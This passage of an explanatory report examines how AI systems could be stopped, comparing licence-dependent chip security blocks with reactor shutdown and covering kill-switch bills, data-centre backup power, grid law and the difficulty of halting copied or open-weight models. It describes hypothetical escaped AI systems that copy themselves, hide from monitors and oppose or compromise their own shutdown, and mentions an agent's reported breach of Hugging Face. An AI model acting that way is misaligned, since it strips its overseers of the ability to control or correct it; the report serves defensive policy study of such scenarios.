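| What the machine needs to run | Neutrons that the reflector sends back | Operations that the blocks perform | A layout with blocks on every important path |
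| What it senses | Low voltage, or a cold coolant pipe | A valid licence | Correct signature checks |
| Trigger | Current to the heater, or a breaking stud | An allowance that reaches zero | A counter that counts correctly |
| Stopping action | Springs push the reflector away | Each block withholds its operation | Circuits that stay off unless permitted |
| End state | Subcritical for good | Stopped until a new licence arrives | The issuer's decision |

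The chip's trigger is in one respect more passive than the reactor's. SNAP-10A's heated link needed a signal and electricity, but the chip's allowance runs down through ordinary use, without a signal. Stopping the chip needs no outside power either, because a chip without power can't compute. The design meets the broad definition of passive shutdown, as long as a block's resting state is off.

A licensed chip is more like an accelerator-driven reactor than like SNAP-10A. The reactor depends on a particle beam supplied from outside, as the chip depends on a licence, and it stops when the beam does. But the chip can store some permission in advance, so it stops some time after the supply ends.

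The deeper difference is in what happens if the designers make a mistake. Once SNAP-10A's reflector was gone, the core was far below critical, and no wiring error could have changed that. If a faulty counter in a security block never reached zero, nothing in the physics of the chip would make the chip stop. Only small parts of the design rely on physics, such as the electrical noise that makes the nonces unpredictable. The rest is logic, and somebody has to design it, check it and confirm that the factory built it as designed.

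A security block responds only to the lack of a valid licence. Like SNAP-10A's low-voltage circuit, it does not detect danger, so a dangerous AI system with a valid licence would keep running. The issuer must judge whether the system is dangerous before the next renewal.

### How close are they to being built?

Ansari sorts 20 ways of governing AI through hardware into currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Ansari rates off-switches built into chips as requiring R&D, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disablement through unrenewed licences gets the same rating, though Ansari also calls it politically speculative because of objections over national sovereignty. Licence checks that use security features already in some accelerators are closer to deployment, if they do not have to withstand a hostile government.

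These ratings come from published work, so they may miss progress that a chip company hasn't published. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Some of the ingredients already exist in the H100, which has keys fused into it at the factory, checks that its basic software is genuine, and can prove its configuration to a remote computer. Petrie and colleagues say they are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, though early versions might have to compromise on security.

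Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, followed by four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If companies had started in April 2026, widespread use would have come five and a half to eight years later, between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last that long, because the plan relies on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips.

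### What Congress is considering

American lawmakers have mostly tried to locate chips rather than shut them down. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, is meant to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, early versions would also have directed the Commerce Department to assess additional mechanisms, including ones that could slow a chip down or switch it off.

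Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling* reported in 2025 that another member of Congress, Bill Foster, a physicist and former chip designer, planned a bill directing regulators to write rules to keep chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. A check at startup is weaker than Petrie's continuous countdown, because a chip that has already started could keep running after its permission lapsed.

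The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to WTFVote's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require some way to detect whether anyone had illegally diverted exported AI chips, which could be as simple as regular inspections. It expressly does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, to require location checks that need new hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

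Security blocks would need new hardware and would stop chips, so the Chip Security Act would not bring them about. In mid-November 2026, the act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman wrote that month in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the final text was due in December.

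### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, opposes any built-in off-switch. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator summoned the company in 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips gave anyone secret access. Nvidia denied that they did, and in August its chief security officer published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues against such features in general.

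Nvidia's main argument is that a control able to disable chips remotely is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments would eventually find. It says good security uses several layers so that no single failure can bring down a system, and that a kill switch would create a single point of failure. Nvidia's processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so a failure could do serious harm. The company also expects that foreign customers would stop trusting American technology if chips had kill switches.

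Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The government kept a way to obtain the keys so it could read messages when it had legal authority. Researchers found flaws in the design, and the plan failed. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Petrie's design addresses some of this. The mechanism would be public, the key on the chip would not give anyone access to the owner's data, and the chip would have thousands of independent blocks instead of one switch. A rule could also cover only accelerators for AI data centres and leave out the processors in scanners and game consoles, as Huizenga's amendment does for its own requirements.

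But much of the objection still holds, because it applies to the issuer. Anyone who could stop the issuer from signing could stop every chip that depended on it. Accidentally losing the signing keys would have the same effect, which is why Petrie wants backups in several places. Nvidia's car comparison, if anything, understates the problem, because with a licence the car would stay parked until the dealer released it each morning.

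Supporters of the Chip Security Act have instead answered Nvidia by agreeing with it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the group does not want backdoors or kill switches either, and that the bill prohibits them. Rejecting kill switches leaves the case for licences undefended. The claim that the bill prohibits them is also overstated, because the clause the group quotes says only that the law should not be read as requiring a kill switch, so a manufacturer could still add one.

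### Who should hold the power to renew?

Whoever signs the licences can stop the chips, so the choice of issuer matters as much as the circuit design. Petrie sets this question aside in the paper on security blocks, but mentions national regulators or a group of countries as possible issuers. Ansari considers the choice of issuer the main obstacle to remote disablement, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could switch off.

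Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main remedy is to divide the power among several governments. A licence might need a signature from any one of them, from a majority or from all.

These rules have very different effects when stopping is the default. If a licence needs k signatures out of n, then n − k + 1 governments must refuse before the chips stop. For five governments, that gives:

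| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Can one government keep them running? | Can one government stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | No | No |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | No | Yes |

Ansari suggests that requiring approval from all or most of a group could reduce any single party's control over the off-switch. A majority rule would reduce that control, but a unanimity rule would increase it, because each government could stop the chips by withholding its signature. Under unanimity, a technical fault in one country could also halt chips everywhere. The rule should require few signatures if the main fear is that a government will abuse the off-switch, and many if the main fear is that a government will let dangerous work continue.

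Other safeguards could limit what the issuers can do. A baseline ruleset would leave owners some computing power whatever the issuers decided. Governments could also prove to one another which licences they had issued, although proving that they had not issued one is harder. Alternatively, the devices could give up the off-switch and only report on how people use them, which Petrie and colleagues say would give states no new power to coerce.

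The proposal's backers expect governments to accept such a system only if they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons technology. They argue that governments would then impose some form of control anyway, and that a system several states could inspect might be better than the alternatives. This is a reasonable argument for preparing the technology but a weaker one for installing it early, because a government could use a finished off-switch for purposes unrelated to catastrophe.

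### Chips already sold

No one can add security blocks to a finished chip. A chip made without them could take over the work of one that had stopped, just as nearby water could replace SNAP-10A's missing reflector.

Older chips, which lack security blocks, could quickly become a small part of total computing power. Petrie cites an estimate that the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, the older chips would provide half the total after ten months and about 4% after four years, even if none were retired. Governments worried about the largest AI projects could then concentrate on the chips that provide the other 96%.

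Despite that percentage, the old chips could still do as much computing four years later as on the day the change took effect, enough to run any AI system they had run before. The calculation also assumes that every manufacturer would take part, but a country able to make its own advanced chips could leave the blocks out. Petrie and colleagues concede that their system would govern only the projects that need the most computing.

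Petrie had earlier proposed that older chips check licences in firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, using security hardware already present. This would be the fastest way to introduce a licence, but it would be weaker because each chip would rely on a single mechanism instead of thousands. For accelerators already in data centres, Petrie and colleagues suggest seals and cameras that would reveal tampering. Those measures need the cooperation of whoever runs the building, or an inspector who can get inside.

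## Can an AI system be stopped by cutting its power?

Cutting the power to an AI system's chips will stop the system. Disconnecting the data centre from the grid usually won't, because its batteries and generators take over. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that American officials have no quick and lawful way even to disconnect a data centre from the grid. A bill in Congress would let the government order a shutdown, but the AI company would have to carry out the order.

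### Built to keep running

A processor stops when it loses current, as the Idaho research reactor did. But a reactor's designers want a power failure to end in a shutdown, while a data centre's designers want to prevent one. They put several stores of energy between the grid and the chips, which typically work like this:

1. When the grid voltage sags or disappears, an uninterruptible power supply, which is a bank of batteries with its own electronics, carries the load almost instantly. The servers keep running.
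2. Control equipment starts diesel generators, which usually take over within 10 seconds to a minute.
3. The batteries last roughly 5 to 15 minutes, which leaves time for another attempt if a generator fails to start.
4. Tanks on the site hold enough fuel for one to three days, and deliveries can extend that for as long as trucks get through.

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses about 8 megawatt-hours in five minutes on batteries and 4,800 megawatt-hours in two days on generators. The generators would burn about 1.2 million litres of diesel in those two days if each litre yields four kilowatt-hours.

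Not every data centre has full backup power. A data centre that only trains models can save its progress and resume after an outage, so its owner may decide that full backup isn't worth the cost. There is a stronger reason to pay for it at a data centre that serves customers around the clock.

Nuclear plants, like data centres, have backup generators, but they use them mainly to cool a reactor that has already stopped and still gives off decay heat. Chips produce no decay heat, so once their power is off, no other system has to keep working to make them safe. This makes a data centre much easier to shut down than a large reactor, provided that the power cut reaches the chips.

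Cutting the power stops the servers immediately if the cut is between them and their backup batteries. After a cut at the substation, the batteries and generators can still power the servers. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button that cuts off the batteries too, mainly to protect staff and firefighters from live equipment.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial." He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, but that a worldwide shutdown is almost impossible. Even a local cutoff requires someone who knows which machines to stop, can reach them and is willing to act.

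### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic United States, has had at least three such events. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes the largest and gives the dates of two similar ones, 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025.

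At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a 230-kilovolt transmission line failed in Northern Virginia, and automatic equipment took it out of service. Data centres in the area began switching to backup power. According to PJM, the first wave removed 2,970 megawatts of demand. The sudden loss disturbed the grid's voltage, which led data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Utility Dive reports that PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a net drop of 3.8%.

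The data centres had disconnected themselves. Power Magazine's *Ride-Through* reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) investigated the same problem in 2024 and found that customers' own protective equipment, not the utility's, had shed all the load. Power Magazine describes the switch to backup as a success from inside each building, because the equipment operated as it was set to. An official who disconnected a data centre from the grid would create the emergency that its backup equipment was designed for.

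Disconnecting many data centres at once could also endanger the grid. A power system must keep supply and demand closely matched, and a sudden loss of demand leaves too much supply. The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, estimated that its system could fail if it lost more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once. PJM's larger system absorbed a bigger loss in July, but anyone disconnecting several of the largest sites would probably have to do so in stages.

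Grid operators are trying to keep data centres connected during brief faults, and PJM is considering such a requirement. Utility Dive reports that similar events in Ireland have removed up to 387 megawatts of demand. Under a proposal it describes from the Irish system operators, a data centre could use its backup during a voltage dip but would generally have to restore at least 90% of its demand within half a second of the grid's recovery. Slides from a February conference held by NERC (2026) recommend a quick return after short interruptions and traditional behaviour in long ones. Measures like these would make data centres less disruptive to the grid but would still let them run on generators through a long outage.

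Some future data centres may have no grid connection to cut. *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026) cites figures showing that, by October 2026, developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres. That is more than the total demand on PJM's system on the morning of the July event. Developers may not build all of it. *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) describes doubts about whether such sites will be reliable and justify their cost. At those that do open, the owner of the private power plant would control the supply and may also run the data centre.

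### The law on pulling the plug

If an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow and could be stopped only by cutting its power, Colgan and colleagues write, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law." Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) describes the obstacle as mainly legal. Grid laws do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go to court. By the time the court issued an order, the system might have copied itself elsewhere.

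Officials can already move data centres off the grid quickly when electricity is short. During a winter storm in early 2026, the US energy secretary authorized PJM, ERCOT and the utility Duke Energy to tell data centres and other large customers to switch to their backup generators (Fortune, 2026). The Energy Department took the same approach during a heatwave that July (Hale, 2026). PJM also wants to be able to force large users onto their generators in an emergency if they haven't brought their own power supply to the grid (Spotlight PA, 2026).

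These orders are meant to leave more electricity for everyone else. They cause little disruption because the data centres can keep running without the grid. Such an order would therefore be a poor way to stop an AI system, even if the law allowed that use.

Colgan and colleagues limit their argument to a middle range of cases, in which the system is moderately dangerous, runs on hardware that officials can identify, and cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. They expect that officials facing a threat to civilization might quickly disregard legal obstacles. If a system can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order, a power cut is unlikely to work. They consider only American authorities, and only the places where models are in use. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so these sites are more numerous, smaller and harder to find than training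 sites.

The paper's conclusion comes from legal analysis, not from an attempt to disconnect an AI system. A court might act faster than the paper predicts, or a utility might cooperate without being sure of its legal position. But legal uncertainty is a problem in an emergency, because a utility that fears a lawsuit has a reason to wait. Even if the legal problem were solved, the generators could still supply power, and the paper describes grid disconnection as a weak backstop at best.

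### Six steps and many owners

Colgan and colleagues place grid disconnection last on a ladder of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer or company using it | The activity is hidden, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
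| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compel others to disconnect it from networks | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and data centre landlords | Officials have to reach many companies, with untested or unsuitable legal powers |
| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

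The last step matters only if the earlier ones have failed. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act, the system may have compromised the tools for stopping it, or people may disagree about whether it is out of control. Colgan and colleagues warn against assuming that these problems are independent, since a capable system that opposed its shutdown might cause several of them at once. As with a common-cause failure in a reactor, the six safeguards would then be much less reliable than they appear.

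*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which someone could intervene, from chips and buildings to software and network connections. Each level has one or more "intervention owners" with the technical control to carry out a shutdown. An intervention owner need not be the AI system's developer or owner.

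Each level also offers narrow and broad measures. On a network, an operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, an operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Cutting the power to one chip could therefore be more precise than having the developer shut down a model for all its users, although the ladder ranks a power cut as the bluntest tool because it happens at the grid.

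To choose a measure, Feldgoise and colleagues write, officials would have to answer several questions:

- Where is the incident coming from?
- Which measure, or combination of measures, would end it with the least disruption?
- Who controls that measure, and how can officials contact them?
- How will anyone check that it worked?

These questions are easiest to answer when a person is misusing a commercial model, because the company can identify the account and suspend it. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, officials may have to coordinate several broader measures with different owners. SNAP-10A's controllers knew which reactor to stop and had a radio command for it. With an escaped AI system, much of the delay may come from finding the right machine and the person who controls it.

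### What the House bill would require

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) deals mainly with who can order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. They were responding to a breach that month of the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI models. Details in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggest that the bill might not have covered the breach, because the breach began inside a test.

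The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has two main tests for coverage. The computing used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test would leave out a new company with a powerful model but few customers, and a developer that kept its model for internal use. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would review the definitions every year, so it could change these limits. According to his office, Congressman Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

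Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

DHS would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and milder measures such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or returning it to an earlier version.

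Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. DHS could order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a covered incident had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others, which require no such harm, include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring system, and pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Any of these counts only if it happens outside structured testing. DHS could therefore act before a disaster, but not solely because it expected an incident.

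A company would have to carry out an order even while contesting it. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider. DHS would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Where the bill applied, this process would avoid the delay of seeking a court order before a shutdown.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. DHS would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing either penalty. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum penalty would be more than 14 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, the maximum would be little more than a third of daily revenue. Fines might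 persuade a reluctant company to comply, but they could not help a company that had lost control of its system.

The bill provides only for commanded shutdown, so the AI system would keep running until officials decided to stop it, issued an order and got the company to obey. The bill does not require a system to stop when permission lapses, as a licensed chip would. It also gives DHS no emergency power over utilities, internet carriers or data centre landlords, unless they are covered AI companies themselves. It strengthens the steps of the Brown ladder that the AI company can carry out, but leaves the last two largely unchanged. This supports the complaint by Colgan and colleagues that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it.

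The bill also requires the company to preserve the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Investigators could then study the system, and the company could restart it if the order proved mistaken.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended.

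### Other proposals and California's order

Feldgoise and colleagues list the House bill alongside three other recent proposals: Senate bill S. 5417, a bill from Representative Thomas Kean, and California's executive order. They describe the group as proposals to require switches that could rapidly interrupt an AI system or restrict what it does. That description fits a shutdown on command and would be compatible with a shutdown by default, but it does not call for the latter.

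Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's order on 18 September 2026, telling state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order has so far produced a request for advice. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that it revived the idea of a kill switch from a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances `Kill Switch'* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that the order also directs the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up recently enacted AI oversight laws.

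According to *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026), the agencies had until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for the most advanced models. Companies would not have to install anything unless California turned the recommendation into a requirement. The wording of that requirement would determine whether a system had to stop when it received a signal or needed fresh permission to keep running.

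Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested the second approach in the interview with Hall. He describes a chip that needs a message from the authorities every minute and stops if none arrives. Like a very short lease, this would stop the chip soon after the authorities withdrew permission, but also during any outage longer than a minute.

Default shutdown would also stop a system when nobody acts. Vermeer points out that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, because stopping a system costs them money and may help their competitors. Under the House bill, a system keeps running while a company hesitates or officials argue, but Nitzberg's scheme would stop it. The people sending the messages would still face pressure to keep approving a profitable system, and might start renewing its permission automatically.

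### A breaker that trips by itself

In September 2026, Ben Rosenfeld proposed circuit breakers that have no network connection and trip by themselves. Such a breaker would not depend on a government order or a company's willingness to obey one. Whether it could stop a dangerous AI system depends on what it senses, what triggers it, how it stops the machine and what state it leaves the machine in.

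Cutting the power is the easiest part of a passive shutdown. An ordinary breaker stores energy in a spring, which pulls the contacts apart when a latch releases. This is passive because it needs no outside power. The breaker has to sit between the backup supply and the chips, because otherwise the batteries would keep the chips running. It also needs maintenance, or its latch could jam, as the latches at Salem did.

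The trigger can be passive too. In a common design, too much current heats a metal strip until it bends and releases the latch. If the breaker has no network connection, nobody can trip it remotely by mistake or send it a false message that all is well. But nobody can use a network to stop the system if the breaker fails to detect a problem, either.

The difficult part is detecting when to cut the power. An isolated breaker can respond to physical quantities such as current, voltage and temperature, or to the passage of time. None of these shows what a program is doing, and a chip may draw the same power whether the program is attacking a hospital's network or analysing the hospital's scans. A current limit might stop an AI system that used far more power than its operators had allowed, but not one that caused harm while using a normal amount of power.

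A breaker on a timer would not need to detect danger. It would cut the power at a set time unless a person reset it by hand, so the system would shut down by default. That person would have to judge whether the system was safe.

The table compares a self-tripping breaker with the two kinds of order discussed above.

| Part of the shutdown | Order under the House bill | Order to disconnect the grid | Self-tripping breaker |
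|---|---|---|---|
| What it senses | An incident that people have identified | An incident that people have identified | Electricity, heat or time |
| Trigger | Order to the AI company | Order to the utility | A limit set in advance |
| Stopping action | The company stops its system | The utility opens a switch | A spring opens the circuit |
| End state | Stopped, with the weights preserved | Probably running on backup power | Off until someone closes the breaker |

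OpenAI is trying to automate the decision differently. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitor that reads the reasoning of other AI systems. The monitor can look for signs of dangerous behaviour that no breaker could measure. But it is a complex program, it depends on that reasoning accurately reflecting what the system will do, and other equipment has to carry out its decision. Rosenfeld's breaker would be harder to interfere with but would trip based on far less information.

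## What changes when the thing to be stopped can be copied?

SNAP-10A was one object in one place, whereas an AI model is a file that can be copied and run on any suitable hardware. Stopping every copy of a model is much harder than stopping one, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. Some effects of a model's work also continue after the last copy stops. Stopping only some copies can still reduce the harm if people find and stop copies faster than new ones start.

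### Does computation have a critical mass?

Cutting a barely critical reactor core in half and moving the halves far apart would make the reaction die out in both, because each half would leak too many neutrons. Sixteen computers, however, would all keep computing if someone divided them into two groups of eight.

A model needs a minimum amount of hardware, mainly memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published for anyone to download. It uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights, about 3%, for each piece of text it processes, but the computer has to keep all of them in memory. The file takes up about 893 gigabytes, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, vLLM's guide to running the model. The guide recommends a machine with eight accelerators. Eight of Nvidia's H200 accelerators have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, so the model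 fits, with some room left for the data it needs while running.

With less memory than that, the machine can still run the model by keeping part of it in ordinary memory, but the model runs much more slowly. In a reactor with a k of 0.99, by contrast, the reaction fades away rather than continuing at 99% power. A model therefore has a minimum practical size but nothing like a critical mass.

Estimates of that minimum vary. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) gives 8, 8, 16 and 32 H200s for four hypothetical models that stand in for frontier systems. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) gave 8 to 16 accelerators for standard designs and 72 or more for designs like DeepSeek's, which use only some of their weights at a time. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has such a design, can run on eight.

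Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the hardware for training at 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s as an example. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in August 2024 had the computing power of 80,000 H100s, and the largest in May 2026 had that of 760,000.

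| Activity | Hardware | Is there a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | 10,000 to more than 100,000 accelerators | Yes, but it falls as methods improve |
| Run a frontier model | 8 to 32 accelerators, or 72 or more for some designs | Yes, but it is low |
| Store or copy a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro | A disk with about 900 gigabytes free | Hardly any |

The training threshold applies only to current frontier models. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that one Microsoft site could complete 23 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI lists that site at 370,000 H100 equivalents, so each run would need about 16,000 of them for a month, or half as many for two months.

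Better methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 every year according to estimates Barnett cites. After two years, a training run that once needed 100,000 accelerators would need about 11,000 at the slowest of these rates and 28 at the fastest. Large sites may also become less necessary. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. The largest of those models was 1/160 the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so they do not show that anyone could train a frontier model this way.

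For now, a government that wanted to stop frontier training could concentrate on a few very large sites, but to stop people from running a finished model, it would have to deal with every machine with eight suitable chips.

### A thousand copies

Suppose officials send a stop command to each of 1,000 copies of a model, and each command works with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that all the copies stop is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and on average one copy keeps running. A site with 10,000 accelerators could run 1,250 copies of a model that needed eight each, so 1,000 copies is not an extreme case.

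| Copies | Chance that all stop | Average number still running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 10 |

A 99% chance of stopping all 1,000 copies requires a command that fails no more than about once in 100,000 tries. If a single command fails once in 1,000 tries, sending it twice would be enough if the two attempts failed independently, because both would then fail only once in a million. But whatever caused the first failure often causes the second as well. For example, sending more commands will not help if nobody knows that a copy exists.

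Shutdown by default changes the calculation, because a copy whose licence lapses stops unless the licence check on its own machine fails. If each check has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, there is a 99.9% chance that all 1,000 copies stop. The risk from unreliable messages is now that copies stop by mistake. If each renewal arrives with probability 0.999 and nobody retries, there is a 63% chance that this happens to at least one of the 1,000 copies in any round of renewals.

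The checks are unlikely to be independent, however, because the copies may use the same kind of chip and depend on the same issuer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw disables every check at once. The default scheme would still stop all the copies nearly 99% of the time, compared with 37% for the stop commands. But when the flaw appeared, all 1,000 copies would keep running, so the average number still running would be about 10, compared with one under the stop commands.

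Hardware without licence checks is a more certain problem. Petrie cites an estimate that older accelerators would still supply about 4% of computing power four years after every new chip had security blocks. If the copies ran on old and new chips in that proportion, about 40 of the 1,000 would be on chips that never needed a licence, so a lapse could not stop every copy.

Cloud companies can cut off their customers, but Ansari notes that this does not affect computers that organizations own. Much of the suitable hardware also lies outside the leading AI companies, according to Epoch AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown relatively straightforward if a system runs only in data centres. They are unsure whether shutdown is technically feasible if the system has spread widely across personal computers.

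### Weights that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model can take the file off its own website, but it can't delete the copies other people have already saved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore calls such releases irreversible. Users can also retrain the model and remove its safeguards fairly easily, which is one reason *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns against relying on prevention alone after a release.

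A licensing scheme for chips cannot recall the weights either, because they remain usable on any hardware that runs without a licence. The House bill would not reach these models, as its sponsor acknowledged. A developer's own shutdown, the third step on the Brown University ladder, would stop only the copies that the developer runs.

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by several months. DeepSeek puts its model about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across a broad set of abilities in the first part of 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. If these gaps persist, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could be available for download well within a year. On Ansari's timetable, chips that check licences would be in wide use no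 earlier than late 2031.

Keeping the weights private leaves more options, but deletion is still hard to prove. Training a model normally creates many copies on different machines, along with saved earlier versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because a developer could delete every copy and still be unable to convince a rival government. Inspectors can't confirm that a file exists nowhere in the world the way they can confirm that a reactor has no reflector.

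Copies that are not running still matter because someone could start them later. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers a case in which authorities disable infrastructure to contain an escaped AI system. The containment might last only as long as the infrastructure stayed off. A surviving system would probably give no sign of its presence, and people would be under strong pressure to switch everything back on.

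### What outlasts a stop

Stopping every copy of a model would not undo what the model had already done. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, and someone cuts its power at noon. The morning's work might leave behind the following:

| Left behind | What could happen after noon | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A message asking an employee to make a payment | The employee pays | Someone reaches the employee first |
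| A program installed on another computer | The program runs that night | An administrator finds and removes it |
| A new access key | Anyone with the key logs in | The key expires, or its issuer cancels it |
| A task passed to another company's agent | The second agent continues the task | The other company stops its agent |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. In this example, the agent is only one component. Each effect that remains after the agent stops needs a different response, often from someone with no control over the agent. A complete shutdown therefore requires a record of what the agent did, as well as a way to stop it.

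These effects resemble decay heat, which also continues after a reactor's chain reaction stops and needs a separate system to handle it. But engineers can use the reactor's operating history to calculate in advance how decay heat will fade, and that heat cannot restart the chain reaction. An access key may work just as well a year later, and a program left on another computer could restart the agent. The amount of computing an agent has done is also a poor predictor of future harm, since one message can do more harm than a month of routine work.

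Engineers can make some of these effects end on their own. If an agent's access keys expire after an hour unless someone renews them, they work like Gray and Cheriton's leases, and most of the agent's access ends soon after the agent stops. Other systems could also drop any task whose sender has stopped confirming it. Neither measure can reverse a payment that an employee has already made.

### Why a few tests prove less about software

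EBR-II's engineers could work up to their full-power tests in steps because small changes in flow or temperature had small effects on the reactor. A test at one power level was therefore good evidence about nearby levels.

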